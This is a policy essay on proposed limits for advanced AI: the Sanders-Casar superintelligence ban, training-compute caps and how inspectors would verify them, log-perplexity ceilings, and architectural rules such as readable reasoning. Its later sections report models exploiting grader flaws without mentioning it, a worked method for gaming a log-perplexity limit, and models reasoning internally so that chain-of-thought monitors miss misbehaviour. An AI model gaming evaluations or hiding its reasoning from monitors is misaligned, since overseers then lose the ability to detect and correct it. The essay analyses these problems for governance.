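Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. According to Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, the bill would forbid building or deploying a system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, as well as any system able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity.

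The first definition depends on which people the machine is compared with. If a system beats the average person at 70 out of 100 tasks but beats specialists at only 40, it is superintelligent by the first comparison but not the second, and a different list of tasks could reverse either result. Sanders and Casar's summary from three weeks before the bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, set a lower bar, covering systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks. The second definition cannot be tested directly and safely. A regulator could only measure separate abilities, such as hacking or persuasion, and guess at their combined effect.

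The bill also covers systems that fall short of superintelligence. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) explains that the ban extends to precursor traits, meaning any that "could lead to" superintelligence, and that the bill names six of them. One is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development, and another concerns circumventing restrictions to hack into computers. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) also reports the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions. The rule is a possession ban, since nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one of these traits, including for use inside a company.

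Testers can look for these traits in an existing model, so the list is more practical than the definition of superintelligence. Finding a trait is strong evidence that the model has it, but failing to find one is much weaker evidence that it does not, because the testers may not have found the right instructions and leading models increasingly recognise tests. Developers also cannot be sure which traits a model will have before they train it. This matters because the criminal penalties, which reach 20 years in prison, cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones.

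Reason mainly objects that the list covers AI already in use. The sponsors said in their own press release that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI" and can get around restrictions to hack into computers. The objection seems correct based on the wording Reason quotes, and the trait of deceiving humans may cover even more models, since almost any chatbot can write a convincing lie. Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems. Supporters who think existing models are dangerous may welcome a ban that covers them, but it would then work as a product recall, which is a bigger step than the bill's title suggests.

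The proposed Department of Artificial Intelligence would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities and the destruction of any superintelligence, but such a recall would be hard to verify. Chemical weapons inspectors could watch a declared stockpile shrink tonne by tonne. A model's weights fit on a few storage drives, so an inspector who sees a company delete one copy cannot tell whether another exists.

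ControlAI, a nonprofit that warns of human extinction, has proposed a similar ban in Britain. Its *UK ASI Draft Bill* would prohibit superintelligent AI and restrict its precursors. The Labour MP Alex Sobel has introduced a private member's bill drawn up by the group, but such bills very rarely become law, according to Out-Law News' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*.

### A narrower ban on self-improving AI

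Casar also wants a "skinny bill" against *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI repeatedly designs better AI. In an interview released on November 11, 2026, he called it an important priority for the new Congress and suggested that some Republicans might support it. When asked how such a ban would work, he pointed to the September bill. But that bill mentions the term only once and does not define it, so the ban would have to rely on the bill's trait about automating or greatly accelerating research.

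"Automate" and "greatly accelerate" can give different answers. Suppose AI takes over a share *f* of the research and does it *s* times as fast as people did, while people do the rest at their old speed. Research as a whole then speeds up by a factor of:

1 / [(1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*]

If AI does half the work instantly, research only doubles in speed, because people still have to do the other half. If AI does 90% of the work ten times as fast, research speeds up about fivefold. A company could therefore automate half its research and still argue that it had not "greatly" accelerated that research. In November 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research. Lawyers could argue about whether doubling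 the speed counts as "greatly" accelerating research, but Reason points out that the word "automate" doesn't need an adverb like "greatly".

An inspector has a better chance of recognising automated AI research in time than of recognising superintelligence, because the research comes before the dangerous system. The inspector can use computer logs to see which experiments an AI agent started and which code it wrote. It is harder to distinguish forbidden research from the ordinary use of AI as a programming tool. For example, if a law required a person to approve every training run, a developer could comply by having someone approve them all without reading the plans.

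### The opponents and Amodei's plan

Some critics accept much of the bill but object to its permanence. Marcus (2026), in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, supports an AI agency and could accept a temporary pause, perhaps for years, but opposes a permanent ban by a single country. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised the sponsors for confronting the danger but called for a "more measured approach".

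Others fear that a pause would let China take the lead. Some people in the technology industry told Casar that they opposed a mandatory American pause without an international agreement. President Trump describes AI as a race that the United States must win, and has told the UN General Assembly that he opposes a "globalist scheme to control" it. Finke (2026) estimates in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that the United States leads China by about seven months, so a longer pause by the United States alone could give up that lead. The bill would pursue international agreements and use export controls to slow development elsewhere, but these measures may take longer than seven months to work.

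Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, quotes employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind endorsing the bill, but gives it little chance of passing in a Republican-controlled Congress.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has called for slower development but opposes a general pause. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he outlined a law that would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the leading companies and let the government block risky training. Companies would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

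Most of this plan applies to models that exist, so evaluators would have something to examine. They could check compliance with the waiting period using records of who used the new model and for what. But somebody still has to decide when a model is "much stronger". OpenAI's suggested limits on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, have the same problem. Blocking training is also harder than blocking a release, because the government would have to act on a forecast. And the delay might slow progress only slightly if engineers kept working with the older model during it. David Sacks, who advises Trump, dismissed the plan as "regulatory capture", meaning regulation that serves the companies it is supposed to control.

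### Why drafters turn to training compute

Regulators can apply a limit on training compute without forecasting what a model will be able to do. Training most language models takes roughly six operations per weight for each *token*, a word or part of a word in the training text. A model with 100 billion weights that trains on 1.7 trillion tokens needs about 10²⁴ operations. The developer chooses the number of weights and tokens before training starts, so a regulator can check the plan before the model exists.

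The regulator can also work from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by their speed and the training time. A leading AI chip of 2023 could sustain about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in training. If 1,000 such chips run for 30 days, or 2.6 million seconds, they perform:

1,000 × (4 × 10¹⁴) × (2.6 × 10⁶) ≈ 10²⁴ operations

The table shows how long clusters of different sizes would need at the same speed per chip.

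| Chips | Time for 10²⁴ operations | Time for 10²⁵ operations |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 289 days | 8 years |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 289 days |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 29 days |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 days |

Even the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act uses a compute threshold for its temporary pause, which would stop work on systems trained with 10²⁵ operations or more until the new department was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Companies would then need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. The threshold is low by current standards, since OpenAI's GPT-4 probably exceeded it in 2023.

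The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that expects superintelligence to cause human extinction unless governments stop it, goes further in a 2025 draft treaty, which would forbid training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require monitoring of runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. The treaty would also require governments to register and monitor any cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips.

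A compute cap is a proxy for the dangers the drafters want to prevent. Finke would prefer to restrict dangerous abilities directly, such as self-replication or advanced hacking, but notes that nobody has defined capability thresholds that developers couldn't game. Scher and Thiergart (2024) studied compute limits for the same reason in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. They preferred approving each system on evidence that it is safe, but thought the science of AI safety was too immature for that.

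Drafters also have to decide which operations count. A developer can use a huge model to write training data for a small one, whose training may stay far below the cap. Keep the Future Human, an essay that argues for compute limits, proposes counting every computation that could have changed the model's output if its result had been different. The small model's total would then include the operations that went into the large one. This closes the loophole but makes the count much harder to check, because inspectors need to know how the training data was produced as well as how the chips were used.

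Sanders had earlier proposed a restriction that would be easier to monitor. The U.S. Senate bill *To impose a moratorium on the construction of new data centers* (2026), which he introduced in March, would halt construction until Congress passes laws to protect the public from AI. A building site is as hard to hide as a battleship was in the 1930s. But companies could keep training stronger models in the data centres they already have.

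### How inspectors would police a cap

Scher and Thiergart, who examined how the United States and China might check on each other, recommend tracking chips rather than searching for secret data centres. The supply chain for AI chips is narrow, so inspectors could record new chips as they leave the factory, or visit data centres to count the chips already installed. Cameras would then show whether any left the building. Chips fitted with a tamper-resistant device could also transmit their location.

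The register would have to be nearly complete. If manufacturers had made a million chips and inspectors could locate 99% of them, the missing 10,000 could perform 10²⁴ operations in three days. But as with missiles under New START, an unregistered chip would itself be evidence of a violation, even if nobody knew what it had computed.

Inspectors must also find out what the registered chips are doing. Scher and Thiergart describe *compute accounting*, in which each data centre logs its work and shows that it has too few unexplained chip-hours for a forbidden run. The run in the example above took 720,000 chip-hours. A data centre with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours a month, so it would have to account for more than 90% of them. One with 100,000 chips would have to account for more than 99%.

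To check the logs, inspectors could repeat a sample of the recorded jobs. Suppose all the jobs are the same size, 1% of the entries are false, and repeating a job always exposes a false entry. Inspectors who repeat 300 randomly chosen jobs then have a 95% chance of finding at least one false entry. But repeating a job requires its code and data, which are among a developer's most valuable secrets. Scher and Thiergart suggest doing the work in a data centre that both sides trust, though they call this "a tall order". The same conflict between detection and secrecy obstructed earlier arms control.

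Power readings reveal less and so may be easier to accept. Training and answering users' questions can produce different patterns of electricity use, but a government could disguise one as the other, and Scher and Thiergart doubt that power readings alone would be enough to detect this. Power readings are also poor at finding small secret sites. A thousand chips with their servers and cooling draw somewhat more than a megawatt, which would not stand out among factories and hospitals.

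Whistleblowers and staff interviews can reveal what meters don't record, such as the purpose of a training run. Scher and Thiergart expect both to be effective and cite strong precedent. But the Soviet biological weapons programme stayed largely secret for years despite its huge staff, and a secret training run on a few thousand chips might need only a few dozen people.

Scher and Thiergart judge that inspectors could probably verify many AI agreements, even soon, if governments were willing to give them access. Most of the technical methods still need years of development, but physical inspections can often replace them. Neither the US nor the Chinese government has so far shown the political will this would require.

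### How a cap weakens over time

A fixed cap allows more capable models every year, because researchers keep finding ways to train them with less computing. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance in language models had halved about every eight months since 2012. If that continued after a treaty took effect, the operations allowed under a cap *C* would, after *t* months, be worth:

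*C* × 2^(*t*/8)

After five years, 10²⁴ operations would achieve what had taken about 1.8 × 10²⁶ at the start. The true gain could be much smaller, since researchers often discover better methods through large experiments, which the cap would forbid. It could be larger if AI did more of the research.

Governments could lower the cap as methods improved, but the old cap would already have influenced how many chips they let people keep outside the monitoring system. MIRI's draft also restricts research that would make training more efficient. This rule would be far harder to enforce than a limit on chips, because a few people with a whiteboard can produce an important idea.

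*Distributed training*, which divides one run among several sites, weakens the cap in a different way. Scher and Thiergart warn that data centres with around 5,000 chips each could jointly carry out a large run, so inspectors may have to monitor even fairly small ones. A single site of that size could reach a cap of 10²⁴ operations on its own in six days. MIRI would limit unregistered clusters to 16 chips, so a violator would need 63 clusters to assemble 1,000 chips. A government could do this, but the sites would have to exchange large amounts of data and more people would know about them.

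A cap on the initial training run also does not limit gains from later training or from extra computing when the model is used. Scher and Thiergart accept that agreements may eventually have to cover these too. Inspectors would then have to examine the chips that serve ordinary customers, and there are many more of those chips than one training run needs.

### When a limit should end

The American bill would end its pause once officials had staffed a department and written rules, even if no one had learned to control more capable AI. MIRI's draft instead has three conditions: a consensus that methods of controlling superintelligence work, strong protection against misuse, and a globally monitored project that develops AI with "due caution". These conditions are closer to the purpose of the limit, but the parties could disagree for decades about whether the conditions had been met.

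Finke's paper, presented at a workshop in Seoul in July 2026, is about this problem. Its scenario is a compute cap that binds China and NATO members, with other countries some way behind. Finke compared earlier agreements, from the Washington Naval Treaty to the Paris Agreement on climate change, and found none that specified how members would know that the agreement had achieved its purpose and could end. They mostly set rules for members that wanted to leave early.

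Finke judges possible conditions for raising the cap by four criteria, in order of importance: how accurately they reflect the danger, how much sovereignty they leave to governments, how easily others can verify them, and whether they have worked before. A fixed date is easy to verify but has no connection with safety, and companies could spend the final months preparing to race. A year without AI accidents is also easy to verify, but it is weak evidence that more powerful systems would be safe, and anyone who wanted to keep the cap could cause one. Progress in safety research is the most accurate condition and among the hardest to define. One model Finke describes withstood 3,000 hours of attempts to get harmful answers to all ten test questions, but when its developers opened the test to the public, several people succeeded within five days.

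Finke therefore recommends postponing the choice. The cap would last five years, while a new organisation worked out conditions covering uncontrolled AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If governments couldn't agree on its proposals, they could extend the cap for two years or let it end. Since an extension needs agreement, this favours whichever government most wants to resume development.

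A government could also withdraw on four months' notice if extraordinary events required it. The Mine Ban Treaty requires six months. Finke chose four because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about that long, and members would need time to respond if an outsider began building one. The short notice period makes the agreement easier to join, but a government could make most of its preparations before giving notice.

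### Autonomous weapons

Diplomats in Geneva have discussed autonomous weapons, a narrower use of AI, for 13 years. Many of the proposals combine a ban with design requirements. In 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross recommended prohibiting autonomous weapons whose effects users cannot sufficiently predict, and those designed or used to attack people. It would allow others but limit their targets, where and for how long they operate, and the situations in which armies use them. A person would also have to be able to supervise the weapon and switch it off in time.

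Some of these requirements resemble the rules on mines. In 2023, the United States and several allies submitted draft articles that included self-destruction and self-deactivation mechanisms among the ways to reduce unintended attacks. An engineer could check for such a mechanism, or for a working off switch, by examining a single weapon.

It is harder for inspectors to tell whether a weapon falls under the ban. A drone that recognises tanks and one that recognises people may have the same airframe, camera and explosive charge, and a software update could turn one into the other overnight. Examining a captured drone would show only the software it carried at the time. Wreckage may not reveal whether a soldier or a program chose the target, although requiring tamper-resistant records of each attack would help. Measuring a weapon's predictability takes many trials, and results from a test range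 may not hold on a battlefield, as the mines in Kuwait showed.

The government experts who start drafting rules in 2027 will have to deal with these problems. They have two years, while the United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement (*U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty*, The Science Diplomat, November 2026).

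## Ceilings on measured AI capability

A cap on training compute limits the resources used to train a model, whatever abilities result. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), proposed limiting the model's measured performance. Developers would agree on a value of *log-perplexity*, a model's average error in predicting the next piece of text, along with other measurements. They would not pass this limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a "concrete milestone". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, backed the proposal, according to Reuters' *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric* (2026).

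A ceiling on measured AI capability would be a performance threshold, like a maximum failure rate. Because lower log-perplexity means better prediction, the ceiling would be a minimum allowed log-perplexity.

### What log-perplexity measures

Before each token in a text, a language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation. The tester looks up the probability the model gave to the token that actually follows, takes the natural logarithm, reverses the sign and averages the results over the whole text:

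*L* = −(1/*n*) × (ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ)

Here *n* is the number of tokens and *p*₁ to *p*ₙ are the probabilities the model gave to the correct tokens. A model that was always certain and right would score 0, and one that always gave the correct token a probability of one half would score 0.69. Researchers also call *L* the *pretraining loss*, because they measure it after pretraining and before reinforcement learning.

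overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists the main values in the essay. The middle column of the table converts each one into a typical probability for the correct token, e^(−*L*).

| Log-perplexity | Typical probability | What OpenAI associates with it |
|---|---|---|
| About 0.99 | 37% | GPT-3.5 |
| About 0.91 | 40% | GPT-4 |
| About 0.76 | 47% | First groundbreaking results in mathematics |
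| 0.68 to 0.70 | 50 to 51% | Further "transformative capabilities" expected |

OpenAI measures log-perplexity on code from its own codebase, which it keeps out of the training data so that models cannot memorise it. It has tracked this metric privately since at least 2019, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026).

Pachocki chose this measure because he sees prediction as the source of a model's general intelligence, and later techniques as mostly making use of that intelligence. Prediction is also equivalent to compression, because a program that predicts a text better can store it in fewer bits. At GPT-3.5's score, 1,000 tokens of OpenAI's code would take about 1,430 bits, compared with about 1,100 at a score of 0.76.

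A developer can calculate log-perplexity repeatedly during training and stop at the limit, whereas a dangerous ability may come to light only in later tests. A limit on log-perplexity also does not loosen as training becomes more efficient. Compute caps do, and this is their main weakness. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) quotes a comment in which a METR employee, speaking personally, made this argument.

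Developers may not have long to agree on a limit. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fitted a trend to OpenAI's figures for 13 models. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year. At the recent rate, it would fall from 0.76 to 0.70 in less than five months, compared with nearly three years at the earlier rate. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is a measurement artefact, and OpenAI acknowledges that its test text is small.

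The proposal does not state where the first limit should be or when it should start (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). The range of 0.68 to 0.70 is an extrapolation from recent progress, and Pachocki writes that he does not know which abilities will appear in that range. His example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which check a model's intermediate text for signs of misbehaviour. Somebody would still have to decide how well the successor must work. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (2026), argued that nobody knows how to get strong evidence that it is safe to resume.

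### Limits relative to people

On November 30, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, argued more broadly for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes "relative to people" in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, quotes their reason, which is that even a perfectly aligned AI, one with the aims its makers intended, might be beyond human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding. Altman added that the limits could rise as confidence in safety measures increases and human abilities grow, according to Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*.

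Log-perplexity is an awkward measure for this purpose. Language models already predict text better than people do, and nobody knows how far a drop of 0.1 takes a model beyond human ability in science or persuasion. A limit set relative to human ability would need tasks that both people and models attempt. Its drafters would then have to choose which people to compare the model with, as those of the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act did.

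### Comparing scores between laboratories

Developers divide text into tokens in different ways. GPT-3 chose from about 50,000 distinct tokens and GPT-4 from about 100,000, according to *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's. Shorter tokens are easier to guess individually, so they lower the average error per token without improving prediction of the whole text.

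Suppose two models read the same file of 1,000 characters.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens in the file | 250 | 350 |
| Average error per token | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Total error | 200 | 210 |
| Error per character | 0.200 | 0.210 |

Model B has a much lower error per token than model A but predicts the whole file less well. A model's probability for a file is the product of its probabilities for the tokens, so their logarithms add up. Model A gives the file a probability of e^(−200) and model B gives it e^(−210), which is about 22,000 times smaller. A limit of 0.70 per token would stop B, the worse predictor, and let A continue. B's developer could also avoid the limit by switching to longer tokens. If the new version divided the file into 250 tokens and its total error stayed at 210, its error per token would be 0.84.

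This problem may affect even OpenAI's own series. GPT-4o divides text into tokens differently from GPT-4, and Don't Worry About the Vase raises the concern that the published values do not correct for the difference.

Testing every model on the same text and dividing the total error by the number of characters would remove the distortion. Several OpenAI employees replied to Davidmanheim that this adjustment was not hard, and they are right about tokens.

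The score would still depend on the choice of text. A model trained mostly on code will do well on code, but that score may be a poor measure of its knowledge of biology. Ivanov offers some reassurance in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, where his estimates of progress in models with published weights hardly changed when he switched from code to web pages or other text. But those estimates describe trends across many models, and a single specialised model could still depart from them. Testers would also have to fix how much text a model may read before each prediction, since more context usually makes the next token easier to predict.

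Keeping the common text secret is a harder problem. Developers who have the text can train on it or deliberately exclude similar text from their training data. If an outside body holds it instead, either that body must run each company's unreleased model or the company must run the test under supervision. The body could write a new text for every test, but then a change in scores might come from the text rather than the model.

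### Kaplan's reply

On December 4, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) by publishing his company's own loss curve. He called loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pre-training, and said he was eager to work on shared measures. But Anthropic also tests on its own private code, so outsiders can compare only the slopes of the two companies' curves, not their levels (oaoage, *Anthropic の研究*, 2026).

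Kaplan first objects that loss does not reflect anything a model learns after pre-training. The table shows some of his figures, as oaoage reproduces them. The capability score comes from Anthropic's internal version of an Epoch AI index, which combines results from many tests by jointly estimating each model's ability and each test's difficulty.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
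| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss but their scores differ by 15.5 points, and The Rupture Brief gives the same values for both. A limit of 0.90 would have blocked GPT-4.5 while allowing o3, which scored 12 points higher. Three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet also had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140.

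Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) scores Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 on its version of the index. If that scale matches the one used for GPT-4o and o1, the gap between those two models is about three-quarters as large. Epoch AI also found that models trained to reason before answering improved two to three times as fast as others on three of its four measures. Those three concentrate on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers and reinforcement learning works best. The capability scores may therefore overstate how much later training adds in other fields. Some of the gain comes from the extra computing that reasoning models use when they answer.

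His second objection is that developers can change the score by reorganising training or reformatting the test. A developer under a limit would want a worse score, which for log-perplexity means a higher one. Suppose a model's true log-perplexity is 0.66 and the limit is 0.70. The developer multiplies every probability by 0.9 and spreads the remaining 10% evenly over all possible tokens. This raises the score by at most −ln 0.9, or about 0.105, taking it to almost 0.77. The model still ranks the tokens in the same order, and the developer can easily undo the change. An evaluator who could inspect the weights and the testing software would probably notice this, but would find it harder to tell if the developer had kept code resembling the test out of training until after the official measurement. Davidmanheim still thinks log-perplexity is harder to game than most alternatives, provided nobody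 deliberately sabotages it.

### Why a cap could increase reinforcement learning

The third objection is that even an honestly applied limit would lead developers to shift money and researchers to reinforcement learning. Once a model reaches the cap, further spending on pre-training is useless to its developer, but spending on reinforcement learning still makes the model more capable. The 1899 rule on bullet jackets left a similar gap, since designers could still make bullets that turn early in the body.

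Ivanov estimated that among reasoning models with published weights, capability at a fixed log-perplexity rose 52% as fast as capability at the frontier (95% confidence interval 35 to 75%). If this held for the leading companies, a year under a cap would still allow roughly six months' worth of uncapped progress (range four to nine months). The real figure could be higher, because the developers of these models were not working under a cap and so had less reason to concentrate on later training.

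Kaplan warns that this "may be a more dangerous path". During reinforcement learning, a model can learn to get rewards in ways its developer did not intend, for example by exploiting a flaw in the program that grades it.

A serious counterargument draws on *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026), which collects evidence that models with lower log-perplexity can do more work without writing out their reasoning, leaving less for a monitor to read. A cap on pre-training would slow this loss of visibility, which makes Pachocki's decision to tie the limit to monitoring more reasonable than it first appears. The published evidence does not settle which danger is greater.

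Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that developers could also spend the pause finding better training methods, then advance quickly when the limit rose. Stein-Perlman prefers compute caps or compulsory delays partly for this reason, although research could continue under those too. Anthropic has adopted its own delay of 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones.

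Kaplan would combine measures of overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. This would make it harder to satisfy the rule by shifting effort from one kind of training to another. The companies would then need to agree on what happens when only one measure passes its limit.

### The likeness to the 1% failure rate

The proposed limit is much like the 1% failure rate for submunitions. Manufacturers and armies tested for that rate themselves, sometimes on favourable ground or without publishing the data. AI developers also test their own models, on private code and with their own software. OpenAI has published its scores but not the text behind them. According to The Rupture Brief, neither of its essays names an outside verifier. Kaplan's post raises the possibility of placing evaluators inside the companies.

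The M85 study could challenge the official failure rates because the duds were still lying in Lebanon. Outsiders usually have no comparable evidence for checking a model's log-perplexity score, because companies rarely give them the pretrained version. Customers receive the model after reinforcement learning, which changes the probabilities it assigns.

With access, though, checking a score would be much easier than checking a failure rate. The same weights produce almost exactly the same result on the same text every time, and the test destroys nothing. An army has to fire hundreds of submunitions to support a claim that fewer than 1% fail, and the result may not hold on softer ground. An evaluator could repeat a log-perplexity test on one copy of a model, but would have to make sure the developer had not substituted a weaker model.

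The failure rate of bomblets tracks harm more closely than a model's log-perplexity does. Each dud is itself dangerous, so halving the failure rate halves the number of duds a barrage leaves behind. Log-perplexity only indicates ability, which only partly indicates danger. An army fires the same kind of bomblet it tested, but a developer can keep training a model after it has passed. Between GPT-4o and o3, the capability score rose by 22 points while the loss barely moved.

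## Requirements on how AI models are built

An *architectural constraint* is a design requirement for AI that governs a model's structure, training or built-in functions. A ceiling on a measured score, by contrast, lets developers build a model however they like. The main proposed constraints would require a model to reason in readable text, accept shutdown, have no goals of its own or stop learning after release.

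Rules on how AI models are built should be easier to check than rules on mines in one respect, because every exact copy of a model has the same weights, while two mines from the same factory can differ. But an engineer who finds a steel ring in a mine knows what the ring does, whereas nobody can yet read a model's weights well enough to predict what the model will do in every situation.

### Reasoning that people can read

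The monitors that read a model's chain of thought are usually AI models themselves. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) explained why such monitoring can work and why it may stop working. Its 41 authors included researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

The argument starts from the *transformer*, the design behind nearly all frontier models. For each token, a transformer passes information upwards through a fixed stack of layers. Later tokens can draw on what the model computed for earlier ones, but information can't get from a high layer back to a lower one unless the model writes a token and reads it in again. If each layer counts as one step, a model with 100 layers can take at most 100 steps in a row without writing anything. For a task that needs 2,000 steps in sequence, it must write at least 19 tokens along the way.

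On hard tasks, a model uses the text it writes as working memory. People can usually understand this text because models learn to write from human text. Models also tend to write down reasoning even when they don't need to, and some have written "Let's hack" before exploiting a flaw in their training. But the text may be incomplete, because a model can write harmless steps while doing the incriminating ones internally. Some dangerous acts also need so little reasoning that a model could do them without writing any of it down.

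A law or treaty could limit the number of steps a model may take for each token it writes. An inspector with the model's code could check this by counting the layers, which is about as objective as counting the submunitions in a shell. The count would have to include repetitions, because a *looped* transformer sends information through the same layers several times. A looped model with 100 layers and four passes can take 400 steps per token.

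Another rule could forbid developers from rewarding or penalising what a model writes in its chain of thought, since such training can teach the model to leave things out. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes a Google safety document that reports this effect in a small experimental run. The model sometimes exploited flaws in the grading instead of solving the task. The share of cases in which it did so without mentioning it rose from 11.2% at the start of the run to 36.4% by the end. In a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden from the grader, the rate at which the model mentioned its exploits stayed about the same. An inspector would need the training code and logs to check compliance with this rule, because finished weights don't show which outputs were rewarded.

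A third option is a performance threshold, a minimum score for how much a monitor can learn from the reasoning. Guan, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI developed such a score in *Monitoring Monitorability*. The score is the share of bad cases that the monitor flags multiplied by the share of innocent cases that it passes. A monitor that flags 90% of the bad cases and passes 80% of the innocent ones scores 0.72, while one that flags everything scores zero. OpenAI released most of the test data in April 2026 (*Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, 2026), so outsiders can run the tests on any model whose full reasoning they can see. But a developer could train on the published tests, so an inspector would also need unpublished ones.

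Korbak and colleagues recommended that developers measure monitorability, publish the results and take them into account, for example by going back to an earlier version if the score falls during training. They did not ask for a binding rule, and they warned that a firm commitment to preserve the chain of thought in its current form could rule out better safety methods, such as training that corrects bad reasoning directly.

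### Newer models are harder to monitor

The concern about new architectures became concrete in September 2026, when *The Information*, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI had built its Astra model with a design that could make its reasoning harder to monitor. draganover describes it as reportedly a looped transformer. If the report was true, said Ryan Greenblatt, one of the paper's authors, it "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date", according to Hashim (2026), in *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*

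In its safety document for Astra, quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, OpenAI acknowledged that the model's chain of thought contained less incriminating information about its misbehaviour than those of earlier models. Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, points out that Pachocki had co-written the 2025 paper recommending that developers report such changes. By publishing the decrease, OpenAI followed part of that advice. But a press report started the public debate about the architecture, and customers cannot check how many layers a model has.

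The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested which mathematics problems models can solve without writing out their working, rating each problem by how long a strong competition student would need for it. Earlier models could solve problems of up to about six minutes, while Astra solved problems of about 40 minutes, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). AISI also found that recent models are better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, although they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. As recently as March 2026, OpenAI had described models' poor control over their reasoning as reassuring in *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) concludes that many of the properties that monitoring relies on are weakening,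 some faster than AISI had expected.

OpenAI researchers Wang, Pachocki and colleagues (2026) traced these changes to different stages of a model's development in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* They used two indirect measures: how well a model solves problems without a chain of thought, and how well it can control what it writes there. Lower perplexity and some architectural changes improved the first ability. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could increase the second. They call both measures imperfect but expect more intelligent models to be harder to monitor. A rule on architecture alone would therefore leave gaps, because a developer could comply and still make the chain of thought less readable through its choice of training data.

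Some of the loss may be reversible. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) reports that extra training can make a chain of thought more informative, even in models where it had deteriorated. Nobody has yet established whether the improvement survives further training or deliberate evasion. A ban on any training on the reasoning could also forbid this repair, so its drafters would have to distinguish rewards for informative reasoning from rewards for reasoning that looks good. That distinction depends on purpose, as does the one between lasers meant to dazzle and lasers meant to blind.

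Models can sometimes misbehave without a monitor noticing, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) and Brodsky's *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* (2026).

The argument for a requirement is that people cannot hold anyone to account for decisions they cannot examine. Winter (2026), in *Suspicious Minds*, argues that progress in AI must not weaken such scrutiny. How much capability a requirement would sacrifice depends on how much better models become when they reason internally. The experts whom AISI consulted for *Loss of oversight* disagreed about whether architectures that reason this way will become dominant. If they do, developers would lose significant capability under a limit on steps per token, and they would have much more reason to evade it than armies had to evade the 8-gramme rule.

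### Accepting shutdown

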